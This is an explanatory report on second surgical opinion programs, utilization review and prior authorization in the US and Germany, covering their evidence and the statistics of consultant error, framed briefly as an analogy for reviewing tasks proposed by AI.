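# Second opinions and utilization review as checks on unnecessary procedures, and on tasks proposed by AI

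## Why outside review of recommended procedures was introduced

In medicine, outside review means that someone other than the treating doctor judges whether a recommended treatment is necessary. In the United States it developed around elective surgery, which a patient can postpone or forgo without undue risk. Insurers and government programs began to demand such review in the 1970s, when they were paying much of the surgical bill and suspected that surgeons operated too often. In this report, the proposer is the doctor who recommends an operation, the reviewer is the separate party who judges the recommendation, and the principal is the person the doctor acts for, here the patient. The same terms apply when an AI system suggests tasks to a user who cannot easily tell whether they are worth doing, and medicine has about fifty years of experience in checking its proposers.

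### Who advises, who earns and who pays

A surgeon who works for fees diagnoses the patient, recommends a treatment and, if the patient agrees, is paid to carry it out. The surgeon may sincerely believe an operation is needed, but earns the operating fee only if one is performed.

Doctors worried about unnecessary surgery before any second-opinion program existed. TIME reported a dinner speech in Manhattan by Dr. Hawley, director of the American College of Surgeons, about operations by badly trained doctors. Hawley attributed them to the fact that nearly everybody now had insurance for the basic cost of surgery, which made every insured patient a paying patient. Another speaker, David Heyman, said doctors in the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York had "no incentive for unnecessary surgery" because they received no extra fee for operating.

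Medical care has never been easy to insure, because it fits each of the textbook criteria for an insurable event poorly. *Origins of Utilization Management* (Institute of Medicine, 1989) lists these criteria: the event can be described unambiguously, the insured person neither wants nor controls it, and it strikes individuals rarely but groups at a predictable rate. Private insurance spread anyway, covering a peak of more than 188 million Americans in 1982. In 1965 Congress added Medicare, the federal insurance program for the elderly, and Medicaid, a joint federal and state program for some of the poor. Governments' share of the country's spending on personal health care rose from 22 percent in 1960 to 40 percent by 1980.

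In *What Is Unnecessary Surgery?*, the economist Mark Pauly (1979) estimated the costs and benefits of removing a child's tonsils and adenoids at 1975 prices. Hospital and doctors charged about $390, of which an insured family paid roughly a tenth, or $39. Pauly valued the small risk of death at another $20 to $60. The total cost was therefore $410 to $450, of which the family bore only $59 to $99. Using British studies of the operation's effects, Pauly valued the benefits, mostly days of illness avoided, at $679, so the operation was worth doing whether one counted the total cost or only the family's share. But a procedure with the same costs and only $200 in benefits would still seem worthwhile to the family, even though its total cost was more than twice its benefit.

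Pauly counted an operation as necessary if a patient who knew as much as the doctor, and who weighed the full cost, would choose it. By that standard, insurance alone can be expected to produce some unnecessary surgery, even if every surgeon is candid. Pauly also argued that surgeons have a reason to slant the information they give patients, through what they say or leave out, when the fee exceeds what their time is worth in other uses. Pauly blamed this on the size of the fee and did not consider payment per operation a defect in itself.

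Patients are badly placed to catch such shading. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge whether it was necessary even after receiving it, and much surgery fits this description. A child whose sore throats stop after a tonsillectomy may have outgrown them, since respiratory illness becomes less frequent in later childhood. Larry Penberthy, a physicist and engineer from Seattle, testified at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985) that a cardiologist had pressed him to have a heart bypass within ten days. Penberthy had just climbed Mount Rainier and did not feel ill, but he refused only after consulting several more doctors and reading the medical articles. His case shows how much work it could take to check a recommendation, even for someone with scientific training. It doesn't show how often such cases occur, because the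 committee had chosen witnesses who had escaped operations.

Supplier-induced demand occurs when clients buy more of a service than they would if fully informed, because the expert who sells it advised them to. If a patient accepts an operation on a surgeon's advice, and would have accepted it knowing everything the surgeon knew, the surgeon has helped the patient without inducing demand. Economists dispute how much induced demand there is, partly because nobody can observe what a fully informed client would have chosen.

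### The estimate of 2.4 million unnecessary operations

The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations heard testimony for *Getting ready for national health insurance, unnecessary surgery* from July 15 to September 3, 1975. In January 1976 the subcommittee, often called the Moss subcommittee after its chairman, Representative John Moss, reported that American surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974. It said these operations cost about $4 billion and caused about 11,900 deaths. It recommended that the government require an independent second opinion before paying for elective surgery under Medicare and Medicaid.

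The subcommittee estimated 2.4 million unnecessary operations by projecting a rate from New York City onto the whole country, not by counting cases in hospital records. A union health plan in the city had been sending members to a second surgeon before elective surgery. Eugene McCarthy, a physician at Cornell's medical college, and a colleague named Widmer studied the plan in 1974. According to Pauly, the second surgeon advised against the operation for 16 to 18 percent of the patients referred. The subcommittee in effect treated every nonconfirmation, meaning a second opinion that does not support the recommended operation, as an unnecessary operation. At that rate, 2.4 million unnecessary operations correspond to a national total of 13 to 15 million operations. The other two figures amount to about $1,700 for each unnecessary operation and five deaths for every thousand, and both depend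 on the 2.4 million estimate.

Pauly found several faults in the projection. New Yorkers had operations at a much higher rate than other Americans, so the share of doubtful operations may also have been higher there. The consultants saw only patients whom a doctor had already referred for surgery, and they might have recommended operations for some of the patients they didn't see. Almost a third of the patients who received a nonconfirmation later had the operation anyway. Pauly's main objection was that a nonconfirmation shows that two doctors disagree but not which of them is right, and neither necessarily knows how the patient weighs pain, risk and expense.

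The American College of Surgeons, the profession's main association, stated its own objections in an August 1983 letter to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, which the Senate Special Committee on Aging later printed. Its director, C. Rollins Hanlon, wrote that nobody had ever defined unnecessary surgery satisfactorily and that the professional literature had "completely discredited" the 1976 extrapolations. He added that the New York research contained serious statistical errors, without specifying them, and that compulsory programs limited the patient's freedom. The college represented people whose incomes were at stake, but Pauly, who had no surgical fees to protect, also objected to the extrapolations, and according to the Institute of Medicine, researchers themselves disavowed this kind of projection.

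The figure of 2.4 million is therefore best set aside, though the true number may still be large. Pauly concluded that nobody had even a vague idea whether unnecessary surgery was common or rare. The estimate nevertheless drew wide attention and helped persuade Congress to authorize trials of second-opinion programs. In 1985 the chairman of the Senate committee, John Heinz, was still citing some 2 million unnecessary operations and a cost of over $4 billion.

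Regional differences in surgery rates gave stronger grounds for suspicion. The Senate committee's staff reported that the likelihood of a hernia repair varied by as much as 380 percent between regions of Massachusetts, and that surgeons in one part of Vermont removed the uterus 300 percent more often than surgeons in another. Illness probably does not vary that much over such short distances. But Pauly pointed out that the differences could also mean that some patients were going without surgery they needed, or that surgery and its alternatives were about equally good and doctors used whichever was available locally. A payer can use such rates to decide what to check, but someone has to look at individual cases to identify which operations to stop.

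### Three forms of review

In a second surgical opinion program, another doctor examines the patient before a recommended elective operation. Patients have long sought second opinions, and doctors have long consulted one another. *Seeking a second medical opinion*, a study from Israel, distinguishes both habits from the programs that insurers impose on patients and doctors to contain costs. Under a voluntary program the payer offers to cover the consultation, while under a mandatory one it will not pay for the operation unless the consultation has taken place. In the mandatory Massachusetts, Michigan and Wisconsin Medicaid programs, patients had to obtain the second opinion but could still have the operation if the second surgeon advised against it.

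Utilization review is the case-by-case assessment, by or for the payer, of whether care is necessary and given in the right setting. The reviewer normally works from the file and never meets the patient. The Institute of Medicine's *Utilization Management* (1989) gives the example of a woman whose doctor has recommended removing her gallbladder. She calls the review firm, which then contacts the surgeon's office. The reviewer accepts that she needs a hospital bed but questions the plan to admit her two days early, and the surgeon agrees to admit her on the day of the operation. The reviewer is accountable to the employer, insurer or other body that pays for the care. If the reviewer decides against the operation, the payer can refuse to cover it, but the surgeon may still operate if someone else will pay. Few patients can afford an expensive operation themselves.

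Under prior authorization, a payer covers a service only if it has reviewed and approved the service before treatment. Payers moved toward this because reviewing claims afterwards, and refusing to pay for care that patients had already received, made everyone involved unhappy. The Institute of Medicine noted that people used "prior authorization", "precertification" and similar terms interchangeably, and some writers also use "prior authorization" for compulsory second opinions.

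| Form | What the reviewer sees | Whom the reviewer answers to | What a negative answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second surgical opinion program | The patient | The patient, within a program the payer sets up | Usually leaves the decision with the patient |
| Utilization review | The file | The payer | Can stop payment, before or after treatment |
| Prior authorization | A request submitted before treatment | The payer | Stops payment before treatment begins |

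Payers became interested in outside review after hospitals' internal review disappointed them. When Medicare began, it left utilization review to committees within the hospitals. Costs rose far beyond the forecasts, and by 1970 a Senate document described the arrangement as "more form than substance".

### Four ways review can act

If operations become less frequent after a payer introduces review, some patients may have declined surgery because the second doctor had doubts. This is the gentlest way for review to reduce operations, and it depends on patients hearing an opinion they can understand and trust.

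The payer may instead have refused payment. Patients resent such refusals, but Pauly noticed that the same people might sensibly want them as members of an insurance plan. A patient who pays almost nothing will accept an operation of small benefit, but the members together pay its full price and may prefer a rule that screens such operations out.

Review can also deter doctors from making weak recommendations, because they know they will be reviewed. This is called the sentinel effect. It can occur even if reviewers never refuse a procedure, and it does not appear in their files because the surgeon never proposes the operation.

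Finally, review can make requesting services laborious. In another of the Institute of Medicine's examples, a man is recovering slowly from a heart attack. The review firm contacts the hospital every third day and never changes the treatment, but the red tape irritates the doctor, and the patient worries that the plan will not pay for part of the stay. A doctor who expects such trouble may stop requesting some services, including good ones.

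It is hard to tell from a payer's statistics whether review deters doctors from proposing doubtful procedures or the work of requesting approval puts them off, since both lead to fewer requests and few refusals. The Institute of Medicine observed in 1989 that refusals to authorize care in advance appeared to be rare. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be useless, or may be so effective that doctors no longer submit doubtful cases. Finding out which is true requires a comparison with doctors who face no review.

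### From the first programs to prior authorization

The United Mine Workers tried to require second opinions in the 1950s, but organized medicine resisted and the effort failed. A New York union fund for store workers succeeded in 1972, working with McCarthy's group at Cornell. Massachusetts passed the first Medicaid mandate in 1976 and put it into effect the following year. Seven states had mandates by 1983 and fourteen by 1990, while Medicare tried only voluntary second opinions during the 1970s. Private employers took up utilization review in the 1980s. In a 1983 survey, only 14 percent of corporate plans required approval before a nonemergency hospital admission, but a different survey in 1988 found such programs at 95 of 100 large firms. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* reports that by 1990, 34 states and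 the District of Columbia relied on review before treatment or admission instead of compulsory second opinions, and insurers had stopped marketing second opinions as a separate product. *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* describes how the second opinion has since evolved from a tool of pre-authorization into a patient's right. American payers now control procedures in advance mainly through prior authorization.

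## How second surgical opinion programs worked

McCarthy's program at Cornell served members of several Taft-Hartley funds and their families. Unions and employers manage these benefit funds jointly. The program ran a voluntary plan and a mandatory plan at the same time, and it provided more than 12,000 second opinions between 1972 and April 1980.

### A patient's path through a mandatory program

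In 1978, Massachusetts required a second opinion for eight operations on Medicaid patients. According to records that the Senate Special Committee on Aging published, these were hysterectomy (removal of the uterus); removal of the tonsils and adenoids, the gallbladder, hemorrhoids, varicose veins or torn knee cartilage; and certain operations on the spine and nose. The program did not review other operations.

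Other states drew up different lists. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* compares the rules of the 14 states that had mandates in 1990. Washington covered two operations, Colorado and Indiana covered 27 each, and Oregon covered every elective operation that involved a hospital stay. Hysterectomy appeared on all 13 itemized lists, tonsil or adenoid removal on 12, and gallbladder removal on ten. Nine states had used the data they had at the start to pick common and expensive operations, but few later checked their choices, and some lists had not changed since the early 1980s. Colorado, by contrast, formally reviewed its list every year.

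The woman did not need a consultation if she had other health insurance besides Medicaid or if her case was an emergency. Philip Nathanson, an official at the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, warned in 1982 that a surgeon could rather easily cite a patient's symptoms to relabel an elective gallbladder removal as an emergency. His colleague James Scott told the Senate committee that patients of the surgeon in Smith Center, Kansas, would have to travel 75 miles for a second opinion. Senator Heinz, who wanted Medicare to require second opinions, answered that his proposal included a hardship waiver.

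Massachusetts handled the remaining cases in two ways. Under what it called the hands-on model, every patient went to a consultant. Under the desk audit model, a reviewer first went through a checklist, approved the cases in which surgery was clearly justified, and sent only the other patients for an examination.

Programs also differed on who could act as the consultant. According to McCarthy, patients in the Cornell program could choose any board-certified specialist, meaning one who had met the profession's standards for that specialty. In 1990, seven of the 14 states accepted only doctors from the program's own panel. Six required board certification or eligibility for it, and the other eight required only a state medical license.

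A consultant who may take over the operation has a financial reason to find that the patient needs one. Seven states therefore prohibited consultants from operating on the patients they reviewed. Six allowed it, and one had no policy. Eleven states restricted business ties between the consultant and the first doctor. Penberthy, the engineer who had refused a heart bypass, told the Senate committee that one of the opinions he got came from another doctor's working partner, and that partners tend to share both a philosophy and an interest in the result. Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey imposed all four safeguards (certification, a panel, a ban on operating and limits on business ties), while Missouri and Tennessee imposed none.

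Consultants in the Cornell program confirmed a recommendation for surgery if they had no doubt that the surgeon should operate. A nonconfirmation meant that the consultant did not think surgery was the most appropriate next step. The consultant might have found nothing that an operation could correct, or might have advised waiting, either to try drugs first or to see the patient again at regular intervals.

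If the two doctors disagreed, a Cornell patient could ask for a third opinion, while a Massachusetts Medicaid patient considering a hysterectomy had to get one. She then made the decision herself, and Medicaid would pay for the operation even if the consultants had advised against it. By 1990 nine of the 14 states followed this payment rule. The other five paid only if the second opinion supported the operation, which gave the consultant roughly the power that a payer's own reviewer has under prior authorization.

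Payment rules were stricter when a patient skipped the consultation altogether. Ten states paid nothing. Pennsylvania paid both the surgeon and the hospital half the usual amount, while Tennessee, Washington and Wisconsin paid the hospital in full and the surgeon nothing. Surgeons in those three states bore the loss, so they had good reason to make sure patients kept their appointments.

### How often consultants disagreed

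McCarthy and Widmer reported in 1974 on 1,356 union patients who had volunteered for the Cornell program. Consultants did not confirm about 24 percent of the recommendations for surgery. The HHS Office of Inspector General later gave McCarthy's 1974 result as 18.7 percent in its report on state evaluations.

The discrepancy seems to come from a mix-up of dates and patients. The Senate committee reprinted tables from an eight-year study of the program by Finkel and colleagues (1981) that report the mandatory and voluntary plans separately. Between February 1972 and April 1980, consultants declined to confirm 1,271 of 6,799 recommendations (18.7 percent) in the mandatory plan and 1,697 of 5,079 (33.4 percent) in the voluntary plan. The inspector general's staff apparently attributed the eight-year mandatory figure to the 1974 article. People who choose to get a second opinion are more likely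 to have a doubtful case than people who are required to get one, so the voluntary plan would be expected to have a higher rate. Pauly's figure of 16 to 18 percent is also close to the mandatory plan's rate.

The figure in Massachusetts was much lower. In *Second Opinions for Elective Surgery*, Gertman and colleagues (1980) studied 2,060 Medicaid patients covered by the state's mandate. Of these, 77.2 percent (about 1,590) took part, 10.5 percent received an exemption and 12.3 percent did not comply. Only 7.7 percent of the participants (about 120) received a negative verdict after a second or third opinion.

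The Massachusetts rate of 7.7 percent is lower than Cornell's 18.7 percent partly because Cornell's counts every negative second opinion, while the Massachusetts rate counts only those that a third opinion did not overturn. About 250 patients also dropped out of the Massachusetts process, twice as many as the consultants finally turned down. If many of them went without surgery because they could not or would not complete the steps, the program's inconvenience may have prevented as many operations as its medical judgments did. Operations under the mandate fell by about 20 percent in its first year, far more than a 7.7 percent rejection rate can explain.

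Later programs reported still fewer disagreements. In 1990, eight states gave the inspector general recent rates, which ranged from 0.59 percent in Oregon to 10.6 percent in Michigan and averaged 4.9 percent. The three states with the lowest rates, Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, refused to pay for an operation if the consultant did not confirm the need for it, while the other five paid regardless. Surgeons may hold back doubtful cases when they could lose the fee, or consultants may hesitate to write an opinion that takes away a patient's coverage. But eight states with different lists of operations are too few to show whether the payment rule explains the difference. Oregon also reviewed every elective inpatient operation, so its consultants must have seen many cases that nobody would dispute, which would lower its rate.

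The rate also depended heavily on the kind of surgery. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, including McCarthy, 1997) reviewed 5,601 consultations from 1993 and 1994 for Local 32B-J, a service workers' union. Consultants did not confirm 9 percent of operations overall, 22 percent in gynecology, and 41 percent in plastic and reconstructive surgery. A program could therefore raise or lower its overall rate by changing which operations it reviewed.

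### Voluntary and mandatory programs

Voluntary programs found more doubtful recommendations per consultation, but few patients used them. In the late 1970s HCFA paid for three-year trials in New York and Michigan, in which Medicare waived the patient's share of the cost of a second opinion and publicized the offer. In New York, 1,763 of about 142,000 patients who had surgery (1.2 percent) obtained one. Participation in Michigan was at most 0.5 percent. The automobile companies and their union also had a voluntary program in Michigan. McCarthy reported that only 1 to 3 percent of eligible patients used voluntary programs wherever the Cornell group had studied them.

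Medicare also ran a national second opinion campaign with brochures and a telephone hotline. In the year to January 1982, it recorded payments for 1,636 second opinions, about one for every 7,000 surgical procedures. That count is probably too low, because some claims may have listed the consultation as an ordinary office visit, but second opinions would still have been rare even if the true number were several times higher.

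The National Governors' Association offered two explanations for the low use. Many patients did not know about the benefit, and others feared they would insult their doctor. The Medicare trials support the second explanation. Even among patients who sought a second opinion, 76 percent in New York and 52 percent in Michigan asked the referral center not to tell their first surgeon. Senator Quentin Burdick of North Dakota described the same reluctance at the 1985 hearing when he spoke of a doctor who was an old friend and had treated him for twenty years. Burdick thought a legal requirement would make things easier for both doctor and patient, because neither would have to take the request personally.

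A mandate raised participation without making it universal. Finkel and colleagues found that about 35 percent of the patients recommended for surgery in Cornell's mandatory plan had a second opinion, against 2 to 5 percent in the voluntary one. Combined with the rest of their data, these figures give a rough estimate of what each plan could achieve. Of every 100 patients advised to have surgery in the mandatory plan, 35 saw a consultant. The consultant did not confirm the need for surgery for six or seven of them, and four of those had still not had the operation a year later. In the voluntary plan, two to five saw a consultant, one or two were told that the need for surgery was not confirmed, and about one avoided the operation for at least a year.

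### What patients did after a nonconfirmation

In most programs, a negative opinion mattered only if the patient acted on it. The Cornell group interviewed patients six months and a year after the consultation. Worner and colleagues searched the union's insurance claims for the following two years, and several states reported what their Medicaid patients did.

| Program | Recommendations not confirmed | Nonconfirmed patients who had the operation |
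|---|---|---|
| Cornell, voluntary plan, 1972–80 | 33.4% | 21.8% within a year |
| Cornell, mandatory plan, 1972–80 | 18.7% | 38.6% within a year |
| Michigan Medicaid, reported in 1990 | 10.6% | About half |
| Local 32B-J, 1993–94 | 9% | Up to 38% within two years |

Patients in Cornell's voluntary plan were much more willing to accept advice against surgery than those in the mandatory plan. Many of them had probably asked for a second opinion because they wanted a reason to decline. Even when the consultant agreed with the surgeon, 25 percent of the voluntary patients had not had the operation a year later, compared with 12 percent of the mandatory patients. The mandatory plan also included patients who trusted their surgeon and did not want a second opinion. Nearly four in ten mandatory patients who were advised against surgery had the operation anyway.

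McCarthy's testimony to the Senate committee was more favorable than the tables the committee reprinted. He testified that between two-thirds and almost 80 percent of nonconfirmed patients in mandatory programs never had the surgery, and that his group had followed some patients for as long as five years. In the tables, 61.4 percent of nonconfirmed patients in the mandatory plan had not had an operation after one year, and only the voluntary patients came close to 80 percent.

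Some patients only delayed their operations. Among nonconfirmed patients in the mandatory plan, 32.5 percent had had the operation at six months and 38.6 percent at a year. The second round of interviews covered 1,634 people across the two plans, down from 2,422 in the first, so part of the rise could reflect who was still in the sample. Either way, a patient who has put off an operation for a year may still have it later, and a year is a short follow-up for a hernia or an enlarged prostate.

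The Cornell interviewers asked the patients without an operation why they had not had one. After a year, 67 percent in the mandatory plan and 77 percent in the voluntary plan said they had followed the consultant's advice. Others had decided that the operation could wait or that they could tolerate the condition, or no longer had symptoms. These shares may overstate the consultant's influence, because some patients may have cited the advice for a decision they were already inclined to make. As a rough comparison, 12 percent of the confirmed patients in the mandatory plan had no operation, even though both doctors had recommended one.

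Medicaid patients were more likely to have surgery despite a nonconfirmation. In Michigan half of them did, and the state later listed this among its reasons for ending the program. The HHS Office of Inspector General found about the same proportion in Massachusetts and Washington. Worner and colleagues studied claims for union members and found no sign of an operation in 62 percent of the 490 nonconfirmed cases, much like the Cornell group's result for mandatory patients in the 1970s. Claims do not depend on a patient's memory, but they miss any operation that another insurer paid for, so the true share without surgery may be somewhat lower.

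The time the second doctor spends with a patient may also matter. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard cardiologist, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging about 100 patients who had come to his clinic after another doctor recommended a coronary bypass. The clinic advised 85 of them to stay on medical treatment, and only nine of those 85 went on to have the bypass. Graboys's team had adjusted the patients' drugs, talked with them at length about their fears, and considered how anxious their spouses were. That was probably much more attention than a single compulsory appointment would provide. However, these patients had sought out a second opinion, so they resemble Cornell's voluntary group more than its mandatory one.

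A second opinion can also lead a hesitant patient to have surgery. HCFA officials wrote in 1983 that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Greater New York had seen some patients go ahead with an operation once another doctor agreed, when they would not have done so on the first surgeon's word alone.

### The second opinion as a patient's right

The form that survives today requires much less of patients. Medicare's *Getting a second opinion before surgery* says patients have a right to have another doctor look at their treatment choices, and leaves them to decide whether and when to have surgery. *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* cites surveys in which between 16 and 42 percent of patients sought a second opinion.

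Germany has turned the right into a formal procedure. Its Second Opinion Directive took effect in December 2018 for hysterectomy and full or partial removal of the tonsils, in both cases only for patients without cancer. The joint committee of insurers and health care providers that issues such directives added shoulder arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on the joint) in 2020, and later added knee replacement and amputation for diabetic foot disease. The directive applies to members of statutory health insurance, which covers most Germans, and the consultation is free.

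Under the German rules, a doctor who recommends an operation must, at least ten days before the operation, tell the patient about the right to a second opinion and where to find an authorized consultant. The doctor should also explain that the doctor or clinic due to operate cannot provide the opinion, that a decision aid exists, and that the patient can take the treatment records to the consultation. The patient then decides whether to get a second opinion. Consultants need at least five years of full-time practice, plus either a qualification to lecture at a university or authorization to train other doctors.

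May, Könsgen and colleagues (2023), in *Does the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?*, surveyed 102 patients whose doctors had recommended one of the first four operations. Of these patients, 73.5 percent said their doctor had told them of their right to a second opinion, but only 41.2 percent had heard that the consultant could not perform the operation, and 31.4 percent had heard where to find a consultant. About 29 percent wanted a second opinion. The researchers also interviewed 26 patients. Thirteen had seen another doctor, but none had done so under the directive. One patient learned of the right the day before surgery, and another at a check-up afterwards. A third patient had the impression that the doctor found it idiotic to have to mention the right.

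Ordinary practice is probably worse than these figures suggest. The researchers found their patients through 69 doctors who had agreed to hand out questionnaires or invitations for a project on second opinions, so these doctors had good reason to remember the directive.

*Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* reports a survey of 136 gynecologists and ear, nose and throat specialists. They supported second opinions in general but tended to see the directive as unnecessary. They complained that it created extra work and that too few consultants met its requirements, and they questioned the choice of operations it covered.

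German health insurers also offer their own second-opinion programs, most often for orthopedic problems and cancer. *Analysis of second opinion programs* (Könsgen, Prediger and colleagues, 2021) describes 44 of them. Two-thirds barred the consultant from carrying out the treatment, almost all were free, and the opinion typically arrived within nine days. In nearly half, the consultant worked only from documents. The median program had 31 users a year. Only 19 percent of the insurers surveyed replied, but they covered roughly 40 percent of people with statutory insurance, so the sample was not limited to small insurers.

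Few Germans use the official routes, but in an earlier survey of the general population, 24 percent said they had obtained a second opinion at some point. Patients in Germany can see another outpatient doctor of their choice without permission, and the insurer usually pays. The directive therefore mainly adds a check on the consultant's qualifications and independence, and few of the patients in the study by May and colleagues had heard enough about the directive to know that it does this.

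## How far a second surgeon's disagreement can be trusted

A nonconfirmation rate would equal the rate of unnecessary surgery only if the second doctor never made mistakes. Second doctors reject some operations that patients need, which raises the rate, and approve some that patients do not need, which lowers it. The early programs included only patients already referred for surgery, so they could detect unnecessary operations but not patients who needed surgery and had not been referred.

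### Surgeons' judgments of identical cases

Researchers can measure disagreement by giving many surgeons the same written case histories, as Rutkow, Gittelsohn and Zuidema did in 1979 for seven operations. Because every surgeon has the same facts, any differences in their recommendations come from the surgeons, not from symptoms that changed between appointments or details that a patient told only one of them.

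Sacks and colleagues later used the same method for appendicitis, bowel obstruction, gastrointestinal bleeding and loss of blood supply to the gut. According to HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*, the surgeons split almost evenly over whether to operate in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a 68-year-old with a bowel obstruction, 15 percent thought the risks of operating outweighed the benefits. Surgeons' estimates of the risk of the same procedure ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

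The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and the conditions were urgent, so surgeons would probably agree more often about a routine hernia. But the patients were hypothetical, so surgeons can evidently disagree this much with no fee at stake. A nonconfirmation is therefore weak evidence that the first surgeon recommended the operation for the money.

A consultant who knows what the first surgeon recommended may also agree too readily, in which case the confirmation partly reflects the first opinion. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which orthopedic surgeons proposed an intervention more often if they knew that the first doctor had proposed one. In another study it cites, about two-thirds of 65 oncologists thought it very likely that knowing the first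 recommendation influences the second.

### The share of rejections that are correct

Three quantities determine how often a consultant's rejection is right. Let p be the share of recommended operations that patients do not need, s the share of these that the consultant catches, and f the share of needed operations that the consultant wrongly rejects. Correct rejections then make up ps of all the cases reviewed, and wrong ones make up (1 − p)f. The share of nonconfirmations that are correct is

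ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 10 percent of recommended operations are unneeded, and that the consultant rejects 70 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 recommended operations, 100 are unneeded and 900 are needed. The consultant rejects 70 of the unneeded ones and 90 of the needed ones. That is 160 rejections, a nonconfirmation rate of 16 percent, but only 70 of them, or 44 percent, are right. Although this consultant judges both kinds of case fairly well, most of the rejections are wrong because needed operations outnumber unneeded ones nine to one.

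These inputs are invented, and nobody can measure s and f without some independent way of knowing who needed surgery. Without s and f, nobody can calculate the share of unneeded operations from a program's nonconfirmation rate. If the consultant catches 70 percent of unneeded operations, a nonconfirmation rate of 16 percent could mean that 23 percent of the recommended operations were unneeded and the consultant never rejected a needed one. It could also mean that every operation was needed and the consultant wrongly rejected 16 percent of them. The New York rates behind the Moss subcommittee's estimate are compatible with either explanation.

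The same consultant's rejections are more likely to be right where doubtful recommendations are common. If 30 percent of operations were unneeded instead of 10 percent, 75 percent of the rejections would be right. If only 5 percent were unneeded, 27 percent would be. Rejections are therefore likely to be more reliable in a voluntary program, which attracts patients with doubtful cases, than in a mandatory one. And if surgeons respond to a program by holding back their weakest proposals, a larger share of the remaining rejections will be mistakes.

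Adding consultants helps as long as they make their mistakes independently. The table compares different rules for rejecting an operation, using the same 1,000 patients and error rates.

| Rule for rejecting an operation | Unneeded operations rejected (of 100) | Needed operations rejected (of 900) | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant advises against it | 70 | 90 | 44% |
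| Two consultants both advise against it | 49 | 9 | 84% |
| At least two of three advise against it | 78 | 25 | 76% |
| At least three of five advise against it | 84 | 8 | 92% |

Requiring two consultants to agree before rejecting an operation prevents nine-tenths of the wrong rejections, but it lets through more than half of the unneeded operations. A majority vote of five consultants does better on both counts, but few patients would attend five more appointments, and few payers would cover them.

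Halasy and Shafrin (2021), in *When Should You Trust Your Doctor?*, reach a similar result with a different model. They represent each doctor's diagnosis as a random number between 0 and 1 and count it as correct if it falls in the middle half. In their simulation, one doctor is wrong 50.1 percent of the time. Averaging two doctors' diagnoses lowers the error rate to 25.8 percent, and averaging five lowers it to 6 percent. These figures depend on the assumption that doctors are right on average, which is in doubt when a whole specialty may favor an operation too much. If most surgeons learned the same mistaken rule, more opinions would only repeat it. The same problem arises with AI models that share errors.

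### Disagreement in recent programs

Doctors in recent programs disagree more often than the consultants of the 1970s did. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of Outcomes From a National Patient-initiated Second-opinion Program*, examined 6,791 opinions that the American company Best Doctors provided in 2011 and 2012. Employees of client firms could request one for free, and a specialist assessed their complete medical records. The second opinion changed the diagnosis in 14.8 percent of cases and the treatment in 37.4 percent. It changed both in 10.6 percent of cases and at least one in over 40 percent.

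In the German program, which the company Medexo runs, specialists also work from documents without meeting the patient. Weyerstraß and colleagues studied 1,414 patients, nearly all with orthopedic problems, who used it between 2011 and 2016. The specialists did not confirm 65 percent of the first recommendations with a recorded outcome. The figure was 68 percent for the spine, 74 percent for the knee and 82 percent for the shoulder.

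Spine surgery has attracted the most research. *Second opinion in spine surgery* (Gattas, Fote and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that 61.3 percent of second opinions differed from the first. Three-quarters of the differing opinions favored treatment without surgery.

The contrast with the 1970s comes partly from who seeks a second opinion and what counts as disagreement. Patients chose to use the American and German services, and many presumably had doubts already. The early programs asked whether the patient should have the operation at all, while Meyer and colleagues counted any change of treatment. Results also vary widely between programs in the same field. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, another review, found that the two doctors agreed on the diagnosis for 53 percent of patients in one study and 96 percent in another.

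A second doctor sometimes recommends more treatment than the first. Victoria University of Wellington's *The thing about second opinions* (2019) describes a study of men with prostate cancer that had not spread outside the gland. The second opinion changed the treatment but not the diagnosis for 40 percent of them, and where the two opinions differed, the second almost always recommended much more aggressive treatment. The surgery can leave men impotent and incontinent, and it is disputed whether such early cancers need it. If the second opinion were the standard of necessity, we would have to conclude that the first doctors had been treating these men too little.

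### What happened to the patients

Researchers can find out who was right only by following patients' health after the two doctors disagree. The longest series of such studies comes from the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a private nonprofit in São Paulo. Since 2011, Brazilian health insurers have offered patients a second opinion there when another surgeon recommends spine surgery. Patients may decline the offer or ignore the advice, and the insurer still pays.

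*Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017) describes a process in which a rehabilitation physician and an orthopedic surgeon who did not perform spine surgery each examined the patient without knowing the first surgeon's diagnosis or proposed treatment. The two then compared their conclusions. If they agreed on surgery, or could not agree, the patient went before a board of nine senior spine surgeons. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 (34 percent) were recommended surgery, and only 66 (16 percent) were recommended the same operation the first surgeon had proposed. The doctors concluded that 47 patients had no spinal condition.

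The hospital then treated 166 of the patients, 67 with surgery and 99 with physiotherapy, acupuncture and other conservative care. After a year, the average pain score, on a scale from 0 to 10, had fallen from 7.6 to 3.1 in the surgical group and from 7.0 to 3.4 in the conservative group. The groups did not differ significantly in average scores for pain, disability or quality of life. A count requested by a reviewer of the manuscript did favor surgery, with 81 percent of the surgical patients having a meaningful reduction in pain, compared with 65 percent of the others.

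These results do not show that the first surgeons were wrong, though they are reassuring for patients who avoided an operation. The second opinion had sorted patients by their apparent need for surgery, so the two groups had different problems. Nobody knows how the 99 patients treated conservatively would have done after an operation, or how many in either group would have improved without any treatment. More than half of the patients went elsewhere, and the researchers could not follow them. Lenza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which opinion was more correct.

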